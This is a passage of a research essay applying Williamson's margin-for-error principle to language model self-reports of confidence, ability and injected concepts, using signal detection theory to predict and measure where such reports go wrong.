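# Margin-for-error predictions for language model reports about their own internal states

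## Margins for error and model self-reports

Under a margin-for-error principle in epistemology, a person can know that a condition holds only if it also holds in every closely similar case. The philosopher Timothy Williamson developed principles of this kind in the early 1990s and later used one to argue that people cannot always know their own mental states, even states as plain as feeling cold. Large language models also produce self-reports, which are statements about themselves in words or numbers. A model may report how confident it is in an answer, whether it can do a task, or whether something unusual is present in its internal processing. If Williamson's reasoning carries over to language models, wrong self-reports should be most common near the borderline between having a state and lacking it. No published study appears to test this idea under the name "margin for error", so most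 of the evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes.

Suppose a user asks a model in which year a minor treaty took effect, repeating the question in a hundred separate conversations, and the model gives the right year 52 times. The user then asks whether the model knows the answer, and it says "yes". If we stipulate that a model knows an answer when it gets it right on at least half of its attempts, "yes" is barely true. With slightly different wording, or a treaty that appeared a little less often in the training text, the count might have been 48, and "yes" would have been false. Unless something inside the model reflects the difference between 52 and 48 and affects the self-report, the model will tend to answer the same way in both cases, so its "yes" at 52 is true by luck. At 98 right answers, "yes" is not true by luck in this way, because small changes would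 leave the count far above half.

A model's sampled accuracy is the share of repeated attempts it gets right. In this example, the boundary is one half, the sampled accuracy at which the description "knows the answer" changes from false to true.

### The cold morning

Williamson set out the argument in full in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In his example, a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends so closely to whether she feels cold that whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Williamson divides the morning into steps of one millisecond, and her sensation changes too little from one step to the next for her to notice.

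A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is in it. Pain, feeling cold and the way things currently look to a person are the usual candidates, and much of the traditional idea that people have privileged access to their own minds depends on them. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, lays out Williamson's case against luminosity as a clash between four claims about the numbered moments of the morning:

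- Luminosity: if the woman feels cold at moment *i*, she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold.
- The margin principle: if she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold, then she feels cold at moment *i* + 1.
- She feels cold at moment 0, which is dawn.
- She does not feel cold at the last moment, which is noon.

At dawn the woman feels cold, so by luminosity she knows it. By the margin principle she still feels cold a millisecond later, and by luminosity she knows that too. Repeating these steps some twenty million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But the story stipulates that she feels cold at dawn and not at noon, so either luminosity or the margin principle must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity, which means that at some moment the woman feels cold and cannot know it. That moment is right next to the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, and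 the argument doesn't show that she lacks this knowledge at dawn.

The reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But the margin principle leads only from *knowing* that one feels cold to feeling cold. One cannot chain its instances together without luminosity, which leads back from the feeling to the knowledge, so the principle does not produce the paradox by itself. Weatherson (2004) grants this difference in *Luminous Margins*, although he rejects the argument against luminosity.

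In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls working on rows of rods in which neighbouring rods are too close in length for the naked eye to tell apart, although the first and last plainly differ. He first used such limits on discrimination to motivate a margin for error in knowledge of quantities, and later noticed that the argument applies to a very wide range of conditions.

*Losing confidence in luminosity* (Goldstein and Waxman, 2020) gives a numerical example in which coldness runs from 0 (extremely hot) to 1 (extremely cold) in steps of 0.01. A person feels cold whenever her value is above a cutoff, say 0.50. Her confidence that she feels cold counts as similar at two points if the points are less than 0.02 apart, and she knows she feels cold only if she really does feel cold at every point where her confidence is similar. At 0.51 she feels cold but doesn't know it, because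 her confidence is similar at 0.50, where she does not feel cold. At 0.52 the only other points with similar confidence are 0.51 and 0.53, and she feels cold at both, so she meets the requirement. The margin for error is this zone around the cutoff, and its width depends on how quickly confidence changes as the underlying quantity changes.

### From safety to a margin

Williamson defends the margin principle by arguing that knowledge requires safety, meaning that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false in similar cases. Srinivasan gives the example of a person who looks out and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put a screen showing rain outside the window. If the rain had just stopped, she would still have believed that it was raining, so she does not know that it is.

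However, safety does not give a margin by itself. *Luminosity Regained* (Berker, 2008) pointed out that safety rules out nearby false beliefs, while the margin principle rules out nearby cases where the condition is absent, whatever the person believes there. If the woman stopped believing that she felt cold in the same millisecond she stopped feeling cold, she would have no false belief that morning, and safety would be satisfied. One could close the gap by requiring that whatever a person knows be true in all similar cases, regardless of belief, but this would rule out most ordinary knowledge. For example, a person looking at a green leaf knows that she sees a green leaf, even though a world in which that leaf has already turned brown is similar to hers in nearly every respect.

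Another possible bridge is that if the woman believes at one moment that she feels cold, she believes it at the next. That cannot be right either, since applying it repeatedly implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold. Srinivasan proposes a weaker claim. She argues that creatures like us do not form beliefs at random, and that someone who believes a thing in one situation has at least some disposition to believe it in a very similar one. A person who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she could easily have believed it a moment longer, when she no longer felt cold, and this makes her last true belief unsafe.

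This premise about dispositions is an empirical claim about a certain kind of believer, and a different kind might not satisfy it. Berker objected that a close relative of the premise, applied repeatedly, leads to a possible person who feels as hot as the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan replies that similarity fades over a long chain of cases, so such a person, if possible, is very remote from the woman in the story. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, warns that defences which pass beliefs or dispositions along from case to case still risk the paradox of the heap.

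### States that carry their own beliefs

The most important reply holds that the feeling and the belief are too closely connected for the belief to occur without the feeling. Weatherson imagines a Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and a belief that he feels cold. That belief ends when the feeling does, so it can never be false, and no margin for error arises. Berker shows that a much weaker link is enough, namely that a person who has done everything she can to settle the question believes she feels cold only when she does. Philosophers call such a link constitutive, because the belief is part of what the feeling consists in, or the reverse.

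Srinivasan's second argument for this situation concerns confidence rather than belief. In her example, a person looks at two rows of what seem to be barns, but only the front row is real. She is 70% confident that the front row is a row of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident about the fakes behind it. She has no false belief, yet it seems odd to credit her with knowledge. If such near-beliefs in falsehoods rule out knowledge, then a constitutive link between feeling and belief is not enough to make the feeling luminous, so long as confidence declines gradually past the point where the feeling ends. Berker thinks this standard is too strict, because a person whose confidence fades exactly in step with her feeling of cold is as reliable as anyone could be. Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the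 fraction of it that is full. Looking at a glass that is one-fifth full, Henry is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, which makes him a poor judge of glasses. She allows that a creature whose confidence changed abruptly at the boundary could have luminous states, but thinks people are very unlikely to be like that.

Others have since defended each side with new arguments. Barz argues in *Luminosity Guaranteed* that a suitable constitutive link ensures luminosity even if we grant the safety condition on confidence. Goldstein and Waxman reject that condition in many cases but still conclude that luminosity fails. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that she relies on it across nearby cases, and argue that near a boundary this chance is too low for knowledge.

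Weatherson makes a concession that may matter more for language models than any of this. He thinks the constitutive reply is plausible for a few states, such as feeling cold, but quite implausible for a state like knowing where to buy the best Guinness, which depends on the pubs as well as on the person. For such states he accepts Williamson's conclusion. Knowing the year of a treaty is the same sort of state, since no self-report can make the year correct.

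### How language models produce self-reports

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers, called activations or, in some papers, hidden states. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this procedure, called sampling, the same model can answer a question with the right year on one attempt and a wrong year on the next. The model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant and shapes how it describes itself.

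Three kinds of self-report are relevant to margins for error. In the first, a model states its confidence in an answer. In the second, it predicts whether it can complete a task. In the third, researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) representing a concept such as "ocean" to the model's activations while it runs, then ask the model whether it detects anything. "Knows" and "reports" are used here in a functional sense that doesn't imply consciousness. A model knows an answer if it gives that answer reliably enough, and it reports a state if it produces a statement about that state.

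Not every use of an internal state is a report on it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model does all its work on hidden states. It reads them even when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word, in its strong sense, for systems that represent their own states as states. The margin argument doesn't require such representation, only a state, a report about it, and the possibility that the report doesn't match the state.

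We need experiments to find out whether they can disagree, and how. Such experiments are worth doing because a researcher can often measure the underlying quantity in a model without asking the model about it, which nobody can do for the woman at dawn. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared what 21 open models reported about their linguistic knowledge with direct measurements of that knowledge, and concluded that the models failed to introspect about it.

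On the constitutive question, the evidence so far favours separate states joined by a causal route. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and the information available to its assessment of itself, and collects results suggesting that these can differ in language models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering, before being asked for a rating, stores it at a different position from the one where it generates the answer, and later retrieves it to state a figure. Retrieval also loses information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence and the model's calibrated answer probability are partly independent readings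 of a richer internal signal, and that neither is complete. The route may also differ between kinds of report. *Don't Ask* (2026) finds that models form ratings of their own emotional state only after the question arrives, unlike their confidence ratings. These findings don't rule out a tight link for some narrower state, but a report that a model retrieves from storage with losses is a poor candidate for Mr Davis's kind of belief.

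Srinivasan's premise about dispositions is harder to settle. In its favour, the probability that a model assigns to "yes" can vary by small degrees. A researcher can estimate the chance of a "yes" by sampling many times, which comes close to Goldstein and Waxman's definition of confidence. If the software always picks the more likely word, the output can flip exactly at the boundary while the underlying probability moves only from 51% to 49%, much as in the case of the two rows of barns. But there are also signs of abrupt change. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues on the model Gemma 3 12B, which readily changed its answers when given contrary advice if its confidence was below a certain threshold, but became suddenly resistant above it. That experiment concerned revising answers, not self-reports, but it shows that a steep switch is possible in these systems.

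Some self-reports hardly respond to the underlying state. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers were right. Such a model trivially satisfies the premise about dispositions, because it gives much the same report even in very different cases. Its false reports would occur wherever its answers are wrong, both near the boundary and far from it.

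## What the principle predicts about errors

The margin principle concerns knowledge: a subject who knows she is in a state must be some distance inside its boundary. It doesn't imply that a subject closer to the boundary will be wrong, and it doesn't rule out errors far from the boundary. A report made close to the boundary can be true by luck, as was the "yes" from the model that got the treaty's year right 52 times in 100.

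Goldstein and Waxman describe an ideally reliable agent who is never wrong but still lacks knowledge near the cutoff for feeling cold. She relies on the claim that she feels cold exactly when it is true. Her confidence is the chance that she relies on this claim across nearby cases, and it falls near the cutoff because she does not feel cold in some of those cases. If her coldness is *x*, the cutoff is *c*, and the nearby cases lie within a distance *d*, her confidence near the cutoff is (*x* + *d* − *c*) / (2*d*). Suppose the cutoff is 0.70, the distance is 0.10, and knowledge requires confidence above 0.70. At a coldness of 0.71, her confidence is only 0.55, and it doesn't pass 0.70 until her coldness passes 0.74. Between 0.70 and 0.74, she is right that she feels cold but doesn't know it.

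An error curve plots the rate of wrong self-reports against distance from the boundary. If a model never misreports its state, its curve is zero everywhere. If a model always claims to know the answer, its reports are all wrong below the boundary and all right above it. The margin principle is consistent with both curves, so predicting errors requires a further assumption about how reports depend on the underlying state.

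### Reports as noisy readings

The missing assumption is that a report depends on a noisy internal reading of the underlying quantity, so two cases with the same true value can produce different readings. This idea is central to signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. In this theory, an observer reports a faint light when an internal signal exceeds some level. Because the signal fluctuates, she sometimes misses a light and sometimes reports one that isn't there.

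Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, extends the model to introspection, replacing the brightness of a light with the intensity of an experience. A patient with a severe toothache has a strong internal response and correctly says that she is in pain. An hour after she takes painkillers, the pain is mild and the response weak, and she may sincerely but wrongly tell the dentist that the pain has gone. So introspection should be less accurate for weak experiences than for strong ones, as the margin account requires. But the model's success in explaining perception doesn't show that human introspection works the same way, let alone that language models' self-reports do.

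The noise model goes further than Srinivasan's premise about dispositions because it specifies the probability of the same report in a similar case. Bricker, in *The Myth of Stochastic Infallibilism*, points out that transmission between neurons is partly random, so identical stimuli can produce different percepts. By contrast, a language model that processes the same text twice computes essentially the same activations, and randomness enters mainly when software samples the next token. The reading can still vary between cases that share a true value. Two questions that a model gets right 60% of the time may differ in topic, length or wording, and any of these could raise or lower the signal behind the self-report. The noise is then the spread of readings across such cases, and a researcher who only repeats one prompt could miss much of it. This spread is separate from chance variation in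 outcomes, as when a model fails once at a task it usually completes.

### The error curve

Let *x* be the true quantity and *c* the boundary, so that the state is present when *x* is above *c*. The reading is *x* plus normally distributed noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. The model answers "yes" when the reading exceeds a criterion *b*. The chance of a "yes" is

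P("yes") = Φ((*x* − *b*) / *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. When the state is present, "no" is the wrong answer, and the error rate is Φ((*b* − *x*) / *s*). When the state is absent, "yes" is the wrong answer, and the error rate is Φ((*x* − *b*) / *s*). If the criterion sits exactly at the boundary, both expressions become

error rate = Φ(−|*x* − *c*| / *s*)

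Suppose the boundary and the criterion are both 0 and the spread is 1. At the boundary, the reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the error rate is 50%. It falls to 31% at a distance of 0.5, 16% at a distance of 1, and 2.3% at a distance of 2. Doubling the spread makes the curve twice as wide, so the error rate at a distance of 2 would be 16%.

The curve never reaches zero, which is a problem for the idea that a margin has an edge. On a strict reading of safety, any random error that could occur in a very similar case rules out knowledge. Bricker compares such errors to a lottery, where very little would have to change for a losing ticket to win, however long the odds. By that standard, no distance from the boundary is great enough, and Bricker concludes that knowledge does not require safety. Yet Williamson, as Bricker notes, accepts in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that perception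 can produce knowledge despite random error. One way to keep the margin finite is to set a tolerable error rate. At 5%, the margin extends about 1.6 spreads to each side of the boundary, and at 1%, it extends about 2.3. The error data don't determine which rate to choose, so experiments can test the shape of the curve but not where knowledge begins.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A criterion can also be displaced, meaning that it sits away from the true boundary. If the boundary stays at 0 and the spread at 1 but the criterion moves to 1.5, the model makes many more false denials than false claims. At *x* = 1 the state is present, but the reading exceeds 1.5 only 31% of the time, so the model denies the state 69% of the time. At *x* = −1 the state is absent, and the model falsely claims it only 0.6% of the time.

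| Distance from the boundary | Errors on either side, criterion at 0 | False denials, criterion at 1.5 | False claims, criterion at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 0.02% |

A researcher who averaged the two sides at each distance could easily miss the displacement. The average error rates are 50% at the boundary, 35% at a distance of 1 and 15% at a distance of 2, which are close to those an undisplaced criterion with twice the noise would produce.

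Sensitivity is how well reports separate cases where the state is present from cases where it is absent, whatever the criterion. The standard measure uses the hit rate, which is the share of present cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of absent cases that get a "yes":

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of Φ. Suppose half the cases lie at *x* = 1 and half at *x* = −1. With the criterion at 0, the hit rate is 84%, the false-alarm rate is 16%, and *d′* is 2. With the criterion at 1.5, the two rates fall to 31% and 0.6%, but *d′* is still 2. Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 65%, although the readings are as informative as before. The share of "yes" answers that are right rises from 84% to 98%, while the share of "no" answers that are right falls from 84% to 59%.

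Language models do differ in this way, at least when they decide whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests their decisions about when to call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

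A yes-or-no answer depends only on the difference between the reading and the criterion, so it doesn't reveal which of them moved, or why the criterion sits where it does. Morales gives the example of a frightened dental patient who, under a powerful local anaesthetic, yelps before the dentist has touched her. Fear may have strengthened her internal response, or it may have lowered the amount of evidence she needs before she reports pain. The same ambiguity affects concept injection, which adds a concept's vector to a model's activations. The injection might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes controls for a general tendency to answer "yes" and for one specific to the experimental setup. The results depended heavily on the prompt, but the controls could not explain some of the evidence of detection.

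Reversing a question can distinguish a reluctance to claim something from a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. Four models turned out to have mainly a preference for "No", while the other twelve still required too much evidence before acting.

### Four patterns of error

If errors centre on the boundary and fade at a similar rate on both sides, the data match the simplest version of the noise model. We shouldn't expect perfect symmetry, because the noise may differ between the two sides. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured confidence in four models from the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. The spread of confidence for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread for right answers, depending on the model. These figures show that equal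 noise on both sides is a simplification, though they don't estimate *s* directly because they include real differences between questions.

One-sided errors suggest that the criterion is displaced from the boundary. A criterion above the boundary produces mostly false denials, and one below it produces mostly false claims. In either case, errors should become rare once *x* is well past the criterion. A test can miss this if it doesn't include states far enough past the criterion. For example, if the criterion is 1.5 and the strongest state tested is at *x* = 2, 31% of reports on even that state would be false denials, which could wrongly suggest that distance from the boundary has little effect.

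A floor is an error rate that remains however far a case lies from the boundary. It can arise when a model sometimes guesses, or invents a report without consulting any reading. Psychologists allow for such lapses by adding two terms to the response curve:

P("yes") = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*) Φ((*x* − *b*) / *s*)

Here *γ* is the rate of false claims that remains at very low values of *x*, and *λ* is the rate of false denials that remains at very high ones. If both are 10% and the criterion is at the boundary, the error rate is still 50% at the boundary, but it falls only to 12% at a distance of 2 and never below 10%. If a model sometimes claims a state it clearly lacks but never denies a strong one, only *γ* is above zero, and the error rate has a floor only at low values of *x*. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that persist at the far ends of the curve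 as lapses, because errors on the easiest cases tested can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of cases.

Faulty grading can also create an error floor, because it can make accurate self-reports look wrong even far from the boundary. Cacioli corrected earlier results after finding that, of one model's answers that human judges accepted, an automatic scorer had missed 53%. The scorer often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence.

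Errors may also be unrelated to the measured distance because the report depends on some other quantity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected 500 concepts at the same strength (the multiplier applied to the injected vector) and ran 100 trials for each. The average detection rate was 38%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected another 63. If strength alone determined detection, nearly all the rates should have been within about ten percentage points of the average. The model tended to detect concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, while irony, karma and pillows were among those it always missed. So equal injection strengths do not put concepts at equal distances in any sense that affects the report. Some other quantity, such as how strongly a concept changes later activations, might correctly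 rank the concepts by how often the model detects them. But a researcher would have to measure that quantity without using the detection rates, or the margin account could explain any result.

Real data can be hard to assign to one pattern. Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on whether a tool would improve a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it would bring the room to normal, and "yes" was correct above zero. In the 21 models whose response curves they examined in detail, "yes" became much more common between −1 and 0, but the rate was roughly flat on either side, and no model answered "yes" reliably more often at 3 than at 1. On helpful actions the median model answered "yes" only about half the time. That could be a floor, or the models may respond to whether an action helps but not to how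 much. In nine of the 21 models, the fitted curve crossed one half but the observed "yes" rate never reached it. A smooth fitted curve is therefore poor evidence of a gradual response unless the raw rates also rise gradually.

### What would count against the margin account

The strongest evidence against the account would be an error rate that stays level or rises with distance from the boundary, provided the researcher has good independent grounds for the distance measure. A minimum error rate that persists at every distance would be less damaging, since errors can still become more common near the boundary. If there were no errors even close to the boundary, that would count against the noisy reading but not against the principle, as Goldstein and Waxman's agent shows.

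A displaced criterion is compatible with the margin account but isn't evidence for it. A model with no noise and a criterion of 1.5 would deny every state between 0 and 1.5 and make no other mistakes. Its errors would all lie close to the boundary even though its readings were perfect. A cluster of errors on one side of the boundary therefore doesn't show that the model has trouble telling similar cases apart.

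Reducing the noise would help distinguish the two explanations. With the criterion at the boundary, halving the spread cuts the error rate at *x* = 1 from 16% to 2.3%. With the criterion at 1.5, halving the spread raises the rate of false denials at *x* = 1 from 69% to 84%, because more accurate readings fall below the criterion more often. Evidence for the margin account would need to show the "yes" rate rising gradually with the underlying quantity, and rising more steeply as the reading improves.

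### Error rates and error counts

The margin account predicts the error rate at a given distance from the boundary, but the number of errors also depends on how many cases lie at that distance. Suppose a test has 100 cases at a distance of 0.5 and 5,000 at a distance of 2, with the criterion at the boundary and a spread of 1. The error rate is nearly 14 times higher in the closer group, but the closer group produces about 31 errors and the farther group about 114. Most of the errors therefore lie far from the boundary, as the account predicts for this mix of cases.

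Errors can cluster near the boundary even when the error rate doesn't depend on distance from it. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time at every distance, which gives no support to the margin account. If 900 of 1,000 test cases lie near the boundary, about 90 of the model's 100 errors will too. A researcher could produce this result unintentionally by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time. The mix of cases that reaches a human overseer can likewise make the same error curve look harmless or alarming. To test the account, researchers need to report the number of cases and the error rate at each distance, separately for each side of the boundary.

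## Measuring distance from a boundary

To plot an error curve, a researcher has to know how far each case lies from the boundary. A good measure of this distance is independent of the self-report. If we used a model's stated confidence to measure what it knows, its reports would match the measure even when they were wrong. The measure should also be comparable across items, because we couldn't put history and chemistry questions on one curve if a distance of 0.2 meant different things for each. Finally, it should be stable when someone rewords the question. If a synonym could move a question across the boundary, the measure would partly reflect the wording.

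Comparability also matters for estimating the criterion. The standard estimate is −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which, as Dong and colleagues point out, depends on a test's mix of examples. Suppose the boundary and the criterion are both at 0 and the spread is 1. If the present cases lie at 1 and the absent cases at −1, the estimate is 0, which is correct. If the present cases lie at 3 instead, the estimate is −1, and the model seems biased toward "yes" even though the model hasn't changed.

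### Sampled accuracy

For knowledge and ability, the most direct measure is sampled accuracy. For *K* answers, each scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong, it is the average:

p̂ = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_K) / *K*

As *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) explains, this average is an unbiased estimate of the true success probability *p*, but only for the way of answering that produced the samples. Changing the settings can move the boundary. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Letting one of them, Gemma-4-12B, reason before answering in Arabic raised the share of facts it knew from 6.5% to 9.0%.

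Aijaz and colleagues drew eight answers per question and sorted the facts into bands, adapting a scheme by Gekhman and colleagues. A fact is known if at least 75% of the answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, drew 32 answers and used different cut-offs: 85% for "highly known", 30% for "maybe known", anything above zero for "weakly known", and zero for "unknown". A fact that a model gets right 80% of the time counts as known in the first study but "maybe known" in the second.

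These cut-offs are conventions, which makes a question such as "Do you know this?" hard to grade. If a model answers "no" about a fact it gets right 60% of the time, the answer may be wrong about its accuracy, or it may reflect a stricter standard for "know" than the researcher's. Asking whether the model would be right on at least half of its attempts removes the ambiguity.

Grading can make sampled accuracy depend on the self-report, though the two look independent. In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, hedged answers never counted as right. Hedging is a kind of self-report, and its frequency varied greatly by language. Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. An audit found that hedged answers containing the right answer made up at most 0.21% of unknown facts, but it can't show what a model would have said if it hadn't declined to answer.

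Letting models decline to answer can change the results substantially. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classified questions that models had answered wrongly. Without an instruction inviting "I don't know", models gave confident wrong answers to 36% of these questions under every variation tried. With the invitation, that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions that models never answered correctly but sometimes admitted being uncertain about rose from 2% to 32%. It is safer to require an answer when measuring accuracy and to ask for the self-report in a separate conversation.

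### Chance in single outcomes

Comparing a model's prediction of success with a single attempt, rather than with repeated attempts, is the main pitfall in testing the margin account, because the errors peak at the boundary even if the model's self-knowledge is perfect. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, any yes-or-no prediction about a single attempt is wrong half the time. At a success probability of 70%, the best prediction is "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time, and at 95% it is wrong 5% of the time. These errors form a curve like the one the noise model predicts, but they come entirely from chance in the outcomes.

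Asking for a probability doesn't avoid the problem. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *Y* be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The derivation in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistics paper, splits the expected squared error into two parts:

expected (*Y* − *q*)² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is chance variation, which no prediction can reduce. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5. The second is the squared gap between the stated and true probabilities, and only this part concerns self-knowledge. The Brier score is the average squared error over many predictions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even a perfect forecaster has an expected score above zero if any true probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

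| True success probability | Stated probability | Chance variation | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

If reports are scored against individual outcomes, a model that succeeds 50% of the time and reports a 50% chance of success has the same expected error as one that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 50%. A test of the margin account should therefore measure the gap between a model's reported and actual success rates, or how often the model places itself on the wrong side of a stated cut-off.

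*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models working at a computer's command line, calculates both a Brier score against single attempts and an overconfidence figure. The overconfidence figure is the stated probability minus the success rate over repeated attempts, averaged across tasks. It removes chance variation on average, but it also lets overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. An error curve therefore needs the size of the gap between stated probability and success rate at each level of success.

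### Sampling noise

Repeated attempts give only an estimate of *p*, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*)

At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 18 percentage points with eight samples, 11 with 20, and 5 with 100. With eight samples, a fact that a model gets right 70% of the time belongs in the weak band but has a 55% chance of being labelled known. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh samples for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same. Only 59.6% of the weak labels did, and the weak band is the most important one for the margin account.

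Sampling noise can also look like a margin for error. Suppose a model always reports correctly whether its true success probability is at least one half, and a researcher checks these reports against 20 samples. If the true probability is 55%, a correct "yes" will look false 25% of the time, because fewer than 10 of the samples succeed. This rate drops to 5% at a true probability of 65% and 0.4% at 75%. The model would therefore appear to make more errors closer to the boundary, even though it makes none. With 100 samples, the rate at 55% is still about 13%.

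Measuring the gap between stated and actual probability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the squared gap between *q* and p̂ is still too large by *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average. This excess is again largest when *p* is one half. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(*K* − 1) corrects for it on average. For yes-or-no reports, a researcher can simulate a perfect reporter with the same number of samples and check whether the real model makes more errors.

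Researchers can take more samples for the cases that need them. In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, a single wrong answer identified an unknown fact with 91% to 97% precision, while separating known from weak facts took at least four samples. A test of margins would need far more than four samples near the cut-off.

### Answer probability and a decision threshold

Researchers can measure distance with fewer resources by using the model's own token probabilities. They take the probability the model assigns to its answer, calibrate it against past accuracy, and subtract a decision threshold. If the model is told to answer only when at least 70% confident, a question with a calibrated probability of 80% lies 10 percentage points above the boundary.

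Calibration holds on average over many questions but can fail badly on any one of them. If a model gives the same wrong year for a treaty with 95% probability, this measure places the question far inside the boundary, even though the model's sampled accuracy is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues warn that confidence and recall can diverge in this way, although in all five models they tested, more than 88% of answers with confidence of at least 0.90 concerned highly known facts. The exceptions still matter because a misleading internal signal could raise both the answer probability and the self-report, and the error would then not show up in the measure.

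The threshold in the instructions may also differ from the one that governs the model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* varied the instructed threshold and fitted a curve to Gemma 3 27B's decisions to answer or abstain. At 80% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold was about 53.5%, although it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%. The instructed threshold is the right boundary for counting errors. The difference between it and the model's own switching point shows that the model's criterion is displaced, and measuring distance from the switching point would hide that displacement.

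### Signal-to-noise ratio of an injected concept

In concept injection, the researcher controls the underlying state directly, so independence from the self-report is easy to achieve. Comparability is harder. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found very different detection rates for concepts injected at the same strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, propose converting the strength *α* of an injected vector *v* to a signal-to-noise ratio:

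SNR = *α* √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations ordinarily vary from prompt to prompt in each direction, and *v*ᵀ is the vector written as a row. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, independent direction. A vector of length 2 at strength 1 has a ratio of 0.5 along the first direction and 2 along the second. If the activations are normally distributed, with the same covariance with and without the injection, the ratio equals *d′* for the best possible detector. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that detector would catch 13% of injections at a ratio of 0.5 and 64% at a ratio of 2.

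Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that their assumptions about the variation are not exact. Σ is also difficult to estimate because activations have thousands of dimensions. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it. Raw strengths are not comparable between concepts even within their experiment, because they did not rescale their concept vectors to equal length.

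Another problem is that the ratio describes what an ideal detector could do with the activations, while a particular model may be sensitive to only some directions. After training to report injections, Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of concept vectors made by the method used in training, but none of the random vectors of the same length. This is unsurprising because the training included random vectors as examples to reject, but the formula would not have predicted it.

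Any strength above zero counts as an injection, so the boundary is at zero and every injected case lies above it. Ordinary runs all have a strength of exactly zero. If the noise is symmetric and the criterion is also at zero, a model would claim an injection in half of its ordinary runs. The criterion must therefore be some distance above the boundary to avoid false claims.

### The smallest change that flips a report

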